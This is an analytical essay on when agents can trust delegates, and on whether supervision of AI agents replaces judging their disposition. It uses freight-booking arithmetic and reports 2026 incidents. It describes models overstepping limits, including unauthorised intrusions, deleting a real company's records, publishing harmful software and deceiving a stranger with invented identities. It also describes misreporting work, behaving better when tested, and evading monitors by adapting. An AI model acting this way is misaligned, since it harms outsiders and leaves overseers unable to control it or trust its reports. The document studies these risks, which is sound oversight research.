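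Przepiorka and Diekmann tested the model in laboratory experiments in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland. Most of their predictions held up, and the results were similar in all three countries. Contrary to their main prediction, however, the chance to send a signal didn't increase the overall level of trust, and it reduced trust under some conditions. They attribute this to the many short-term participants who honoured trust for unselfish reasons. This explanation supports Bacharach and Gambetta's point about all-in payoffs, but it may not apply to software agents, which need not share the participants' scruples.

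According to Bacharach and Gambetta, the signs of trustworthiness that are hard to mimic all involve identity. A doesn't need to understand B's character if it can establish that B is the same agent that treated it well before, or that B belongs to a group whose members did. Digital signatures reliably show that two messages came from the same key, but B's owner could sell the business along with its key and reputation. Judging B by its group is more doubtful. Chandrasekharan points out that people also treat skin colour and sex as signs of trustworthiness, which makes prejudice part of the same problem.

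### How much mimicry to expect

A sign that is easy to produce can also be reliable if faking it is dangerous. Chandrasekharan's example, which he calls controversial, is a species of sparrow whose black bib indicates aggressiveness. A weak bird can easily have a black bib, but other birds can expose it by picking a fight, and they punish it severely.

A delegator that relies on exposure must decide how often to check. The more fakes there are, the more useful a check is, but frequent checks discourage fakes. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models this as a game. If detection is moderately accurate, mimicry may be rare even when the stakes are as high as in a genocide. The amount of mimicry depends on how much the potential victims care about catching mimics, not on the mimics' own preferences.

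Suppose a background check costs A 4, exposes 80% of impostors and never accuses an honest agent, while an impostor that gets through costs A 200. Checking is worthwhile for A if the share of impostors times 0.8 × 200 is more than 4, which means a share above 2.5%. If the share were higher, A would check everyone and most impostors would give up. If it were lower, A would stop checking and they would return. The share therefore settles at 2.5%, as long as there are enough potential impostors to reach it. If impostors had twice as much to gain, A would have to check more often, but the share would stay the same. If an undetected impostor cost A 1,000 instead of 200, the share would fall to 0.5%.

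These figures are encouraging only if A can detect impostors. If a check exposed 10% of them instead of 80%, the share would settle at 20%. A can look up whether B's company exists and has a licence, but it can't look up B's intentions.

### Making betrayal expensive

One agent may not need to know another's motives if it can change the other's payoffs. Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, distinguish individual-level trust, which depends on what one agent believes about another's honesty, from system-level trust, which comes from rules that force agents to behave well. Their example is an open auction, where bidders can trust the auctioneer not to tamper with the bids because everyone hears them.

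A penalty is the simplest rule of this kind. B gains 50 by defecting, since a betrayal brings it 60 and an honest job 10. If B loses 100 when someone catches it, and p is the chance of that, defection is worth

```
50 − 100p
```

If B keeps the 50 even when it is caught, it does better by keeping its word only if p is above one half. If A could also take back the 50, that threshold would fall to one third. Raising the penalty to 200 instead would lower it to one quarter.

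B pays the penalty only if A notices the betrayal, proves it, and finds someone who can pay. If the chances of these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, p is only 0.43, and B gains about 7 on average by defecting. B acts on its own estimate of p, so a penalty that B doesn't expect has no effect on its choice.

The penalty also has to fall on something B can't discard. Ramchurn and colleagues describe an agent that sells poor goods, leaves the system once it has the money, and rejoins under another name. If a new identity costs 10, B can limit its loss to 10 by abandoning the old one, so it gains at least 40 by defecting, however large the official penalty is.

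A certificate can help here by connecting B to a registered company that is difficult to replace. Chandrasekharan's compiler ID had the same purpose. He points out that threats of prison or exclusion work on people because those things feel bad, and that they wouldn't work on a robot. For a software agent, the penalty has to reach the owner, who can then correct or withdraw the agent. A certificate of identity can therefore give A a reason to raise its estimate of d even if it contains no information about B's motives.

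Penalties work less well when A can't distinguish a betrayal from an honest failure. If A fined B 100 for every failed booking, an honest agent with c at 0.95 would pay 5 per job on average, half of its fee. An honest agent with c at 0.60 would pay 40 on average and should turn down the job. A penalty meant to improve disposition would instead select for competence, and A would lose some honest agents.

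### Reputation and newcomers

The loss of future business can also deter betrayal, and A can impose it without going to court. Ramchurn and colleagues report a simulation by Wu and Sun in which sellers bid for contracts and agents learn from experience. When buyers always cooperated, sellers learned to exploit them. The buyers then learned to play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move. The sellers eventually found that cooperation paid better in the long run.

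If several clients share their experiences, B has more to lose from cheating any one of them. The economist Partha Dasgupta, whom Chandrasekharan cites, compares reputation to a capital asset that its owner builds slowly and can quickly destroy. If B is about to leave the market, it has less reason to behave well because it has little future business to protect.

Reputation doesn't help A judge an agent that has no record. If A won't hire newcomers, it never finds out which are reliable. In a system where agents come and go quickly, this can stop delegation almost completely. Burnett, Norman and Sycara modelled this problem in a 2011 conference paper, *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*. They argued that a delegator should use controls to make a first job acceptable, and that the first job then provides evidence for later ones.

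In their model, a delegate chooses between high and low effort, and high effort costs it more. The delegator can simply hire the agent it trusts most, or it can use any of three controls: offer a payment that depends on the result, pay to observe the delegate's effort, or take into account how the result will affect the delegate's reputation. If no arrangement is worth its cost, the delegator keeps the task.

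A payment has to leave the delegate at least as well off as refusing the job, and it has to make high effort the better choice. In the simulation, the most reliable agents succeeded almost always with high effort and about 75% of the time with low effort. High effort cost them 1 unit more and raised their chance of earning a success bonus by about 25 percentage points, so the bonus had to be about 4 units to make high effort worthwhile. Another type of agent performed at random whatever its effort, so no bonus could make high effort worthwhile for it. To set the right bonus, a delegator needs to know how much effort changes each agent's results.

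Burnett and colleagues calculate the value of reputation from the price an agent can charge, since an agent with a worse reputation must charge less to compete. Suppose the best rival succeeds 90% of the time and charges 1, so a client expects to lose 0.1 to failure. An agent with an 80% reputation can then charge at most 0.5, because 20% of 0.5 is also 0.1. If one success would raise its reputation to 82%, it could charge about 0.56 for its next job, and if one failure would lower it to 75%, it could charge only 0.40. So besides its payment for this job, the agent has about 0.16 at stake in what it can charge for the next. An agent with no rivals has no such stake, since clients have to use it whatever its reputation.

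The simulation had 40 delegators and 500 potential delegates, which met in temporary groups of ten. Each group lasted five rounds, and an agent could hire or consult only members of its current group. In every round, each agent had a 1% chance of leaving, and a new agent of the same type replaced any that left. A delegator gained 12 from a success, lost 1 from a failure, and lost 2 for observing a delegate's effort. Burnett and colleagues ran the simulation for 500 rounds with different sets of options.

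| Options open to delegators | Average gain per interaction |
|---|---|
| Simple trust in the agent | 1.8 |
| Payment by result, without monitoring | About 0 |
| Payment by result, with monitoring available | Rising to about 2.4 |
| The same, with reputational incentives added | About 3.6 |

Payment by result did worse than simple trust because delegators that never observed effort couldn't learn how much effort mattered. Once they could monitor, they did so often at first and less as they got to know the delegates. They never stopped, because new agents kept arriving.

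These results support using controls with strangers, but the simulated conditions were fairly favorable to delegators. A delegator lost only a twelfth as much from a failure as it gained from a success, so it could learn from bad choices without losing much. In the freight example, A loses twice as much from one betrayal as it gains from a success. The worst that simulated delegates could do was make little effort, and they reported their own costs truthfully. Monitoring also measured their effort without error. A could monitor B only if B agreed to open its records, and A would then have to trust that the records were complete.

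### Public commitments

B can also make a public promise. Singh (2011), in *Trust as Dependence*, offers a way to describe what such a promise adds without a theory of either agent's beliefs. Singh treats trust as a conditional expectation that connects two agents, and a commitment as its counterpart:

```
T(A, B, pay, book)     A trusts B to book if A pays
C(B, A, pay, book)     B is committed to A to book if A pays
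```

A's trust becomes fully active when A pays. If B makes the booking, A has nothing more to expect under this arrangement. If B never makes it, B has betrayed A's trust. These rules don't depend on what happens inside either agent, so they apply to people, companies and simple programs. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, by contrast, the delegator needs beliefs about the delegate's intentions.

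Trust and commitment can exist separately. If A pays B because B has always booked promptly, but B never promised to, B can let A down without breaking a commitment. If B did promise and then fails, A can complain to others or demand compensation. Singh also distinguishes a delegate that merely happens to produce the result from one that stays committed until it does. The difference would matter to A if B received a better offer halfway through the job.

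Singh notes that an agent can rationally act on a commitment only if it also trusts the other party to keep it. His logic contains rules for reasoning about trust but doesn't determine whom to trust. He compares these rules to those of probability, which constrain how estimates fit together but don't supply the estimates. When a delegate fails, the logic allows the delegator to trust it less in other matters, but which matters and how much less depend on the case.

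A third party's commitment can be more useful than the delegate's own. In Singh's main example, a driver must choose a mechanic to repair a damaged car. The driver wouldn't trust just any mechanic, but the insurance company commits to getting the car repaired. That may give the driver more reason to trust the mechanics the insurer has approved, or it may limit the loss if one of them fails. If the freight association promised to compensate A for failed bookings, A could worry less about B's disposition, but would instead need to believe that the association was willing and able to pay.

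Before A grants any authority, B can make its promise more precise by signing a statement that its software will refuse purchases above whatever limit A sets. A can then choose a limit that the software can apply, and use the statement as evidence if B exceeds it. But B's company runs the software and could change this rule after B signs.

### Can a test certify disposition?

Some parts of good conduct are observable enough to certify. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose that an online platform must let a user's AI agent operate the user's account if the agent meets a published standard, and may refuse any other agent. The standard would cover, among other things, whether the user authorised the agent and can withdraw that authority, whether the agent keeps records that others can audit, and whether it collects only the data it needs. The agent loses this protection if it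 exceeds its authorisation, ignores a revocation, bypasses security or exposes other people's data.

Zhang and Xu argue that without liability rules or certification, an agent's provider has too little reason to invest in safety, because other people bear part of the harm. In their model, investment lowers risk, and the certifier sets a maximum level of risk. The certifier measures risk with some error, so it has to require a margin. Suppose the maximum is 10 and measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. To be 95% sure of passing, an agent must have a true risk of about 6.7 or less. Some unsafe agents will still pass, so Zhang and Xu want monitoring, liability and the power to suspend an agent after certification.

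This is a reasonable way to certify that an agent stays within limits, and it could give a carrier good grounds for admitting B. But it leaves out much of the disposition that matters to A, since B can leave A's order at the bottom of its queue without exceeding any limit. The model also uses a single quantity for both an agent's skill and its compliance, as Zhang and Xu acknowledge, so it can't show which of the two a certified agent has more of.

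An agent that intends to betray its clients can pass a direct test of loyalty by behaving well when it recognises the test, or for as long as a test is possible. Tests of skill mostly avoid this problem, because an agent that can't fill in a customs form can't pass an honest examination on customs forms just by deciding to.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models sometimes said they were being evaluated. Recognising a test doesn't by itself show that a model behaved differently because of it, but it makes a passed test weaker evidence of good disposition.

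Suppose that half of all agents are badly disposed, and that a test exposes 90% of the bad agents that don't notice they're being tested and none of the ones that do. Well-disposed agents always pass. If none of the bad agents notice, an agent that passes has about a 91% chance of being well disposed. If a quarter of them notice, the chance falls to about 75%. A harder test wouldn't bring the chance back to 91%, because the bad agents that notice would pass that too.

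The tester could make tests look like ordinary jobs, for example by sending B orders from invented customers. B would then have to treat any order as a possible test. This works best for small orders, because a fake order for a container of phones is harder to make convincing. B could still behave perfectly on fifty small orders while waiting for a large real one to abuse. A can protect itself by keeping each order small enough that B would gain less by abusing it than by keeping A's future business. With the figures used earlier, that business is worth 100 to a long-term agent, so A shouldn't send even that agent an order it could gain more than 100 by abusing.

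## Does supervision in a hierarchy make disposition irrelevant?

Suppose the manufacturer buys the company that runs B1, the skilled booking agent that misuses 40 orders in every 100. A and B1 are no longer peers, because A can now give B1 instructions, read its records, cancel a booking before it goes out, and replace B1 with other software. With these powers, A may no longer need to know what B1 would do if left alone.

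### The argument from supervision

When A was B1's peer, it had to predict B1's choices before handing over the order, but as a supervisor it can respond to them as they happen. A sets the goal, so B1 doesn't decide whose shipment comes first. A also watches the work and stops anything it objects to. If B1 keeps causing trouble, A replaces it. On this argument, A only needs to recognise bad conduct when it occurs, which seems easier than working out B1's motives in advance.

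Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, goes further and calls delegation inherently hierarchical. He studies how people supervise machines such as uncrewed aircraft. In his account, a supervisor with authority over some goals and resources gives part of that authority to a subordinate, which must then make decisions within it. Castelfranchi and Falcone use the word more broadly, so that an agent can also delegate to a stranger.

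Miller's more important claim is that the supervisory relationship "defines the attitudes which all adherents should adopt", because a subordinate's role includes a duty to follow instructions. Strangers have to guess at each other's attitudes and intentions, and they often misjudge them. The instructions also give the supervisor a standard for judging the work. If A tells B1 to book the cheapest sailing before Friday and B1 books a more expensive one, A can ask whether B1 misunderstood the order, lacked access to the cheaper carrier, or ignored what it was told.

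The weak point is the word "should". A role determines how a subordinate ought to behave, but employees sometimes steal from employers who have the right to command them. Miller had another reason for confidence in machines, writing in 2014 that they had never tried to mislead a human supervisor into believing they were following instructions while pursuing other ends. If that were still true, supervising a machine would mostly mean checking its competence, but several incidents in 2026 make his claim hard to rely on.

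Miller himself acknowledges another limit, that no supervisor can spell everything out. Writing instructions for every contingency would amount to writing the program, so delegating would save no work. Supervisors therefore depend on a "backplane" of shared, unstated rules and priorities. A football captain, for example, doesn't have to tell the team not to shoot the opposing players. Miller notes that some machines have a little of this built in, such as aircraft that return to a set point when they lose contact. When the backplane is missing or the subordinate understands it differently, the subordinate does things the supervisor didn't expect.

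### Control as a substitute for trust and a support for it

Castelfranchi and Falcone analyse control as monitoring combined with intervention. They accept the common view that control and trust are opposites, but only for trust in the delegate. The more A checks B1's bookings, the less it relies on B1's willingness to make them properly, so in that sense control substitutes for trust.

A's decision to delegate, however, depends on whether it trusts the whole arrangement to get the goods booked, and control can support that wider trust. A might not trust B1 enough to use it alone, but might trust B1 together with a good monitor. Control can also improve B1's conduct directly, since B1 has less reason to attempt a misuse if it expects A to notice. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish this influence on the delegate from control that catches a mistake and limits the damage. They add that the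 influence can also make conduct worse, since people who feel that their employer distrusts them may work less willingly.

Control also requires trust. A has to believe that the monitor works, that its operator is paying attention, and that B1 will accept a correction. Supervision therefore moves some of A's uncertainty from B1 to the means of controlling it, which is an improvement if A knows more about its monitor than about B1.

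### What supervision is worth

Without supervision, hiring B1 was worth −24.2 per job, made up of 55.8 from the orders it attempted and a loss of 80 from those it misused. Suppose that supervision costs A 5 per task and stops a share m of the misuse, and that a stopped act costs nothing more. The value becomes

```
V = 55.8 − 80(1 − m) − 5
```

If A stops 90% of the misuse, B1 is worth 42.8 per job. A breaks even when it stops about 36.5% of the misuse (m ≈ 0.365), so even a monitor that misses most of it could make B1 worth hiring. B2, the less skilled agent that misuses only 5 orders in 100, gains much less from supervision.

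| Share of misuse stopped | Value of B1 | Value of B2 |
|---|---|---|
| No supervision | −24.2 | 31.8 |
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 31.8 |
| 0.8 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| 0.9 | 42.8 | 35.8 |
| 1.0 | 50.8 | 36.8 |

Once A can stop more than 80% of misuse, B1 becomes the better choice. Supervision makes skill matter more because it prevents most of the harm that B1's bad disposition would otherwise do to A.

Supervision also lets A decide with a rougher idea of d, the chance that B1 tries. Suppose A knows only that d is between 0.4 and 0.8. Without supervision, B1 could be worth anything from −82.8 to 34.4, so A can't tell whether to hire it. With m at 0.9, the range is 20.2 to 65.4, so A should hire B1 for any d between 0.4 and 0.8. A still needs an estimate of m, but this is easier to get, because A can run examples of known misuse through its own monitor and count how many it stops. A has no such test for B1's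 future intentions.

Even in this best case for the argument, disposition keeps some value. If A stopped every misuse, B1 would be worth 50.8 per job, while an equally skilled agent that always tried would be worth 88, because stopping B1 from selling a customer's details doesn't book the customer's shipment. A could pass the stopped orders to another agent, but it would then need to know whether that agent could and would do them.

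### What a supervisor can't observe

The calculation treats m as a fixed property of A's monitor. Economists who study the principal-agent problem have reason to doubt this. In their standard model, a principal can't observe the effort of the agent it hires, only the result, which also depends on luck. The principal has to design a payment that makes effort worthwhile for the agent. Economists call the agent's unobserved choice a "hidden action" and the resulting risk "moral hazard".

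A supervisor can read B1's records as well as see its results. But if B1 books a slow carrier, the record may not show whether it did so because the faster ones were full or because the slow one paid a commission. To find out, A would have to look up what space was available that morning, which is much of the work it wanted B1 to do.

Suppose that 25 of B1's 40 misuses leave a trace that A can recognise in time and 15 don't. If A stops all 25, m is 0.625 and B1 is worth 20.8 per job. But B1 can learn which misuses A stops. If it changes its methods so that only 10 of the 40 leave such a trace, m falls to 0.25 and A loses 9.2 per job, although A's monitor works as before.

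If an agent merely makes mistakes, its errors don't move to wherever A isn't looking, so last month's estimate of m should still hold. To know how long its estimate will last, A needs to know whether B1 is careless or trying to avoid detection. For an agent that adapts, the estimate of m therefore depends on the judgement of disposition it was meant to replace.

### Success after correction

Supervision can also hide how well the subordinate performs on its own. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, separates an agent's "raw" success rate, before anyone corrects its work, from the "corrected" rate after a reviewer has fixed some of the errors:

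```
corrected success = raw success + (1 − raw success) × share of errors caught

0.90              = 0.667       + 0.333             × 0.70
```

In Azevedo's example, the agent gets two thirds of its work right and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors, so the finished work is 90% correct. Judging the agent by the finished work would overstate its ability by a factor of 1.35 (90% divided by two thirds). Azevedo calls this effect "masking" and describes it as a kind of moral hazard that the reviewer creates, rather than the agent.

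The same thing could happen with B1. Suppose A stops 36 of the 40 misuses and successfully makes those bookings itself. The manufacturer's records then show 93 successful bookings in 100, of which B1 made 57. A manager who sees only the 93 might conclude that B1 no longer needs supervision. If A then stopped checking, B1 would go back to losing 24.2 per job.

Azevedo tested the theory in computer simulations with 80 to 144 kinds of task, repeating each experiment 20 to 30 times. When the rule for granting authority used only corrected success, it gave agents 36% more authority than their own performance justified. That experiment overstated competence by a factor of about 1.4, though Azevedo elsewhere gives about 1.8 as typical. The difference may come from how much the reviewer checks, because for a weak agent the formula gives roughly 1.8 if the reviewer checks everything and 1.4 if it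 checks half. More thorough review improves the finished work but also increases the overstatement of the agent's competence.

Azevedo also applied the measure to a reconstructed software project in which 2,400 items passed through a generator, a reviewer, three parallel checks and a final decision. Masking was greatest at the reviewer, where the raw rate was 0.62 and the corrected rate was 0.90. In another simulation, each stage built on the corrected output of the one before, and the overstatement grew from 1.77 at the first stage to 2.20 at the fifth.

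These experiments are weak evidence about real workplaces. The simulator uses the same assumptions as the theory, so agreement between them mainly shows that the mathematics is consistent. The simulation also leaves out the hidden-action problem, because its agents never adapt to their reviewer and the reviewer always catches the same share of errors. But the central point follows from the arithmetic whenever a reviewer fixes anything, so it needs little evidence.

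Azevedo proposes recording the outcome both before and after correction, and using the first figure to decide how much authority an agent should have. This can be difficult because nobody sees how the original work would have turned out once a reviewer has changed it. It is easier for A, which stops each misuse as B1 attempts it. Each stopped misuse is direct evidence about d, as long as A records it against B1 and doesn't just list the shipment as booked. A also has to record why orders failed, since raw success doesn't distinguish B1 from B2.

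### How many agents can one supervisor watch?

In management, the span of control is the number of subordinates one superior oversees. Suppose A has time to check 40 jobs a day, and each booking agent handles 40. A checked job is worth 42.8 with B1 and 35.8 with B2. An unchecked job is worth −24.2 with B1 and 31.8 with B2.

| Agents of the same kind | Daily value with B1s | Daily value with B2s |
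|---|---|---|
| One | 1,712 | 1,432 |
| Two | 744 | 2,704 |
| Three | −224 | 3,976 |

A should choose B1 for a single agent but B2 for two or more, because most of the extra work will go unchecked. The number of agents A can usefully supervise therefore depends on their disposition, that is, on how they behave when A isn't watching.

Azevedo gives a formula for the minimum share of work that a reviewer must check. Suppose the finished work must be 80% correct, the agent gets 55% right on its own, and the reviewer catches 65% of the errors in whatever it checks. Checking everything would raise the share of correct work by 0.45 × 0.65, or about 29 percentage points. The agent is 25 points short of the target, so the reviewer has to check at least 85% of the work. With that much checking, delegating to the agent may save very little. If checking everything would still miss the target, Azevedo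 recommends not delegating until someone improves the agent or the reviewer, or divides the task into easier parts.

In the simulations, a shortage of review capacity reduced quality by 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1. The next most damaging problem, which Azevedo calls adversarial drift, reduced it by 0.035. Sending work to the most suitable reviewer and checking the most uncertain items first raised quality only slightly, from 0.545 to 0.579.

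A supervisor might also save time by checking only occasionally. Azevedo estimates how long a system can run without intervention by dividing its margin above the required quality by the rate at which quality declines. The reconstructed software project had a margin of 0.064 and lost 0.012 per period, so it could run for about five periods. In the simulations, this method overestimated the safe time by about 20%. It also assumes that quality declines gradually, but a subordinate that decides to abuse one large order shows no gradual decline beforehand.

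The supervisor can also be software. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to use software this way in 2026 when it looked for cases in which its models had entered outside computer systems without permission during tests. It first searched about 141,000 records of model activity and found three incidents. It later discovered a fourth, from January, among relevant records that the search had left out. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

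No human staff could have read that much, so the case shows how far software can extend one supervisor's span. But Anthropic depended on Claude to recognise misconduct by other versions of Claude. Someone who supervises through an AI model also needs beliefs about that model's competence and disposition.

### Acts that a supervisor can't undo

B1's value of 42.8 rests on the assumption that a stopped act causes no further loss. That is reasonable for a booking that A can cancel. But if B1 has already sent a customer's details to a buyer, A can't undo the disclosure by dismissing B1.

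Suppose A notices 90% of the misuse, but half of it only after the harm is done. Then m is 0.45, and B1 is worth 6.8 per job. The required m also rises with the size of the loss. If the job were a container of phones instead of crates of chairs, and a misuse cost 2,000 instead of 200, A would need to stop about 94% of misuses in time to break even, so the same monitoring would be too weak.

Two of Anthropic's incidents had effects of this kind. In one, a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. In the other, a model deleted a real company's records after mistaking the company for the fictional target of its exercise. Both incidents happened during security tests that should have had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

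Noticing a problem quickly may not be enough if the response is slow. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September 2026, when a model that OpenAI was training got past a restriction on internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A booking agent could send thousands of messages in that time.

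The safest course is to require approval before any act that can't be reversed. Miller similarly recommends that a system that lets pilots direct uncrewed aircraft should raise the problem before carrying out an instruction that would use up the fuel an aircraft needs to get home. A could let B1 compare carriers freely but hold every message that contains customer data until someone has read it. These checks take time and again limit how many agents A can supervise. A also has to know beforehand which acts are irreversible, and B1 may find one that A hasn't thought of.

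### The 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, encountered several of these problems together in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the usual safeguards, so the 21% rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

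AISI was able to stop the agents quickly. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

The monitoring worked less well. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, up to three days before anyone noticed. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, and AISI had no live monitoring of the test itself. AISI had the authority to correct and stop the agents throughout, but for most of that time it didn't know it needed to.

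In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented identities to persuade a stranger to accept harmful code into a public software project, but the stranger refused. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Some of that vigilance came from people outside AISI who had never agreed to supervise its agents. A supervisor that credits its own monitoring for such luck will set m too high.

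The incident also shows what happens when Miller's backplane is missing. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that seemed unnecessary for models whose training was supposed to cover it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI has since begun adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and has concluded that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing to respect its limits.

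### Instructions, answers and explanations

In a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether better information or a clear order would have stopped Mythos 5. They recreated the most serious run in a simulation with no internet access, restarted the model from a summary of its work so far, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

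After about four additions, when asked, Mythos 5 usually said that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But when the researchers let it resume the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added an explicit order not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

The last result supports Miller's view that a supervisory relationship depends largely on instructions. A plain order had far more effect than 16 reasons to stop. It still failed 12% of the time, though Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such orders would normally appear in the model's main instructions, where they might be more effective.

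The gap between answers and actions is a bigger problem for a supervisor. If A asked B1 whether selling customers' details was wrong and B1 correctly said yes, A would learn something about what B1 knows but little about what B1 would do in the middle of a difficult job. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often continued even though they said, when asked, that continuing would cause real harm. The size of the gap depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, three models showed a clear gap.

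A supervisor that reads a subordinate's reasoning can be misled by it too. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic tested several monitors on the earlier incidents involving its own models. Monitors that could block actions live caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards caught every incident except the one with the 15 infected systems, where the reasoning convinced them that nothing real was at stake. A supervisor does better to judge what a subordinate is about to do, and to check its explanation like any other claim.

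### Agents that know when a supervisor is watching

Observation can change the behaviour that a supervisor is trying to measure. The seventh model in the follow-up investigation, Opus 5.5, never continued the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be under evaluation, which generally led models to hold back. The result is reassuring about how the model behaves under observation, but it doesn't show how the model behaves otherwise.

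The effect can also help a supervisor. Suppose A openly checks half of B1's orders, at an average cost of 2.5 per job, and B1 attempts every order it knows A will check. If B1 still misuses 40% of the rest, it misuses 20 orders in 100 instead of 40, and B1's value rises to 31.9 per job. Secret checks on a random half that stop 90% of the misuse in those orders would give only 9.3. Open checks do better here because they make B1 try more often, which is the influence Castelfranchi and Falcone describe.

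But if B1 makes up for lost opportunities by misusing 40 of the 50 unchecked orders, the total returns to 40 in 100 and A loses 26.7 per job. In both cases, A sees 50 checked orders and no misuse. It can tell the cases apart only by secretly looking at some of the unchecked orders or by receiving customer complaints. If A stopped checking altogether because it took the clean record as proof that B1 had reformed, it would make the same mistake as a manager who judges B1 by its corrected work.

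### A model that OpenAI didn't release

The power to replace a subordinate is most useful before the subordinate has done any damage. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for complex tasks with little human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests it sometimes continued without checking back for instructions. It also showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did, such as not accurately disclosing what it had done.

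This counts in favour of supervision, because OpenAI found the problem through its own tests and did not release the model to the public. But OpenAI based that decision on its assessment of the model's disposition. If monitoring and correction could make disposition irrelevant, OpenAI could have released the model and relied on them to control it. The public accounts give no failure rates, so they don't show how far the model fell short or how much supervision it would have needed.

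Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before the work is complete. In the cognitive theory of trust's terms, it had become more persistent. Persistence is part of a good disposition when it keeps B1 working on a difficult booking, but an agent that won't give up may also be less willing to stop at a limit. Jain said that OpenAI found it hard to balance the two.

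Inaccurate reporting is a particular problem for a supervisor, because a subordinate's own account is often the easiest way to follow its work. A can check B1's reports against the carrier's records to see whether a booking exists. But A has no outside record of whether B1 also copied the customer list, so it may have only B1's word.

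## What happens to both beliefs when a delegate delegates again?

A's beliefs about B, and any power A has over B, don't extend to an agent that B delegates to. Suppose A and B are peers again, and A gives B an order along with a credential for A's carrier account. B passes the booking to a third agent, C, and signs a further credential for C, as A's credential allows. The carrier checks the chain of certificates and accepts C's booking, although A has never heard of C.

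The carrier can use the certificates to determine whether each link is valid, but trust doesn't build up link by link in the same way. A's trust in B consists of A's beliefs about B, and B's trust in C consists of B's beliefs about C. Both sets of beliefs can be correct even if A has no beliefs about C.

### Why A can't simply adopt B's trust in C

In *Transitivity in Trust*, Falcone and Castelfranchi use their cognitive model to determine when one agent can adopt another's trust. In their example, a patient trusts a doctor, and the doctor trusts a mechanic. The patient should trust the mechanic only if she also thinks the doctor is a good judge of mechanics, since garages may regularly cheat the doctor.

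The inference seems safer when the task stays the same, because an agent that books freight well probably knows what good booking looks like. But judging other agents is still a separate task, so Falcone and Castelfranchi make the connection an explicit premise. Applied to freight, the argument runs:

```
A trusts B to book freight.
A believes that B trusts C to book freight.
A believes that B is as reliable at judging freight bookers
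    as it is at booking freight.
Therefore, A trusts C to book freight.
```

The third premise also covers B's standards, because a reckless agent may trust a candidate that a cautious one would reject on the same evidence. The second premise requires only that A believe B trusts C, so B could mislead A by recommending an agent it doesn't trust.

Even if B is honest and judges skill perfectly, C may be less willing to work for A than for B. In an example from *Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson 2013), Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has always looked after his car well. Carol takes good care of his car because she would like to go out with him. Bob is right to trust Carol and honest with Alice, but Alice gets worse service.

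According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, C's willingness carries over to A only if C's reason for serving B also applies to A. If C works for money, A can become a customer too. Friendship, gratitude and a superior's authority don't carry over so easily. C may also try harder because B relies on it, and A's reliance might not have that effect.

When B passes A's order to C, C is still dealing with B, which helps A as long as B wants the same things from C that A does. But if B loses nothing when C sells A's customer list, C could sell it and still book promptly to keep B's business.

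Christianson distinguishes trust from reliance, which does pass down the chain. If A relies on B and B relies on C, A relies on C whether it knows this or not. A therefore bears the risk of C's failure without forming any belief about C. *Why isn't trust transitive?* describes this kind of problem as B effectively adding to A's trust assumptions. A may have trouble finding out what B has added, because B may not want to reveal whom it trusts.

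### Three delegates who must all succeed

Suppose B prepares the customs papers, C books the ship, and another agent, D, arranges the truck to the port. The shipment leaves only if all three succeed. A gives each a 0.9 chance, taking skill and willingness together. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three succeed is

```
0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729
```

A might accept a 10% risk of failure from any one delegate, but a chain of three carries a 27% risk. With seven, the shipment would fail more often than not.

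Agents built on the same language model may fail together. Suppose the model misreads the paperwork for 5% of shipments, and all three agents then fail. To average 0.9 overall, each must succeed on about 94.7% of the other shipments. If their failures on those are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.95 × 0.947³, or about 0.81. Depending on how much their failures overlap, this chance can range from 0.7, if no two agents ever fail on the same shipment, to 0.9, if all three always fail on the same ones.

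A shared model therefore improves the odds for this chain, but it makes backups less useful. If A gave the whole job to all three agents and needed only one to succeed, its chance of success would be 0.999 with independent failures but only 0.95 with the shared misreading.

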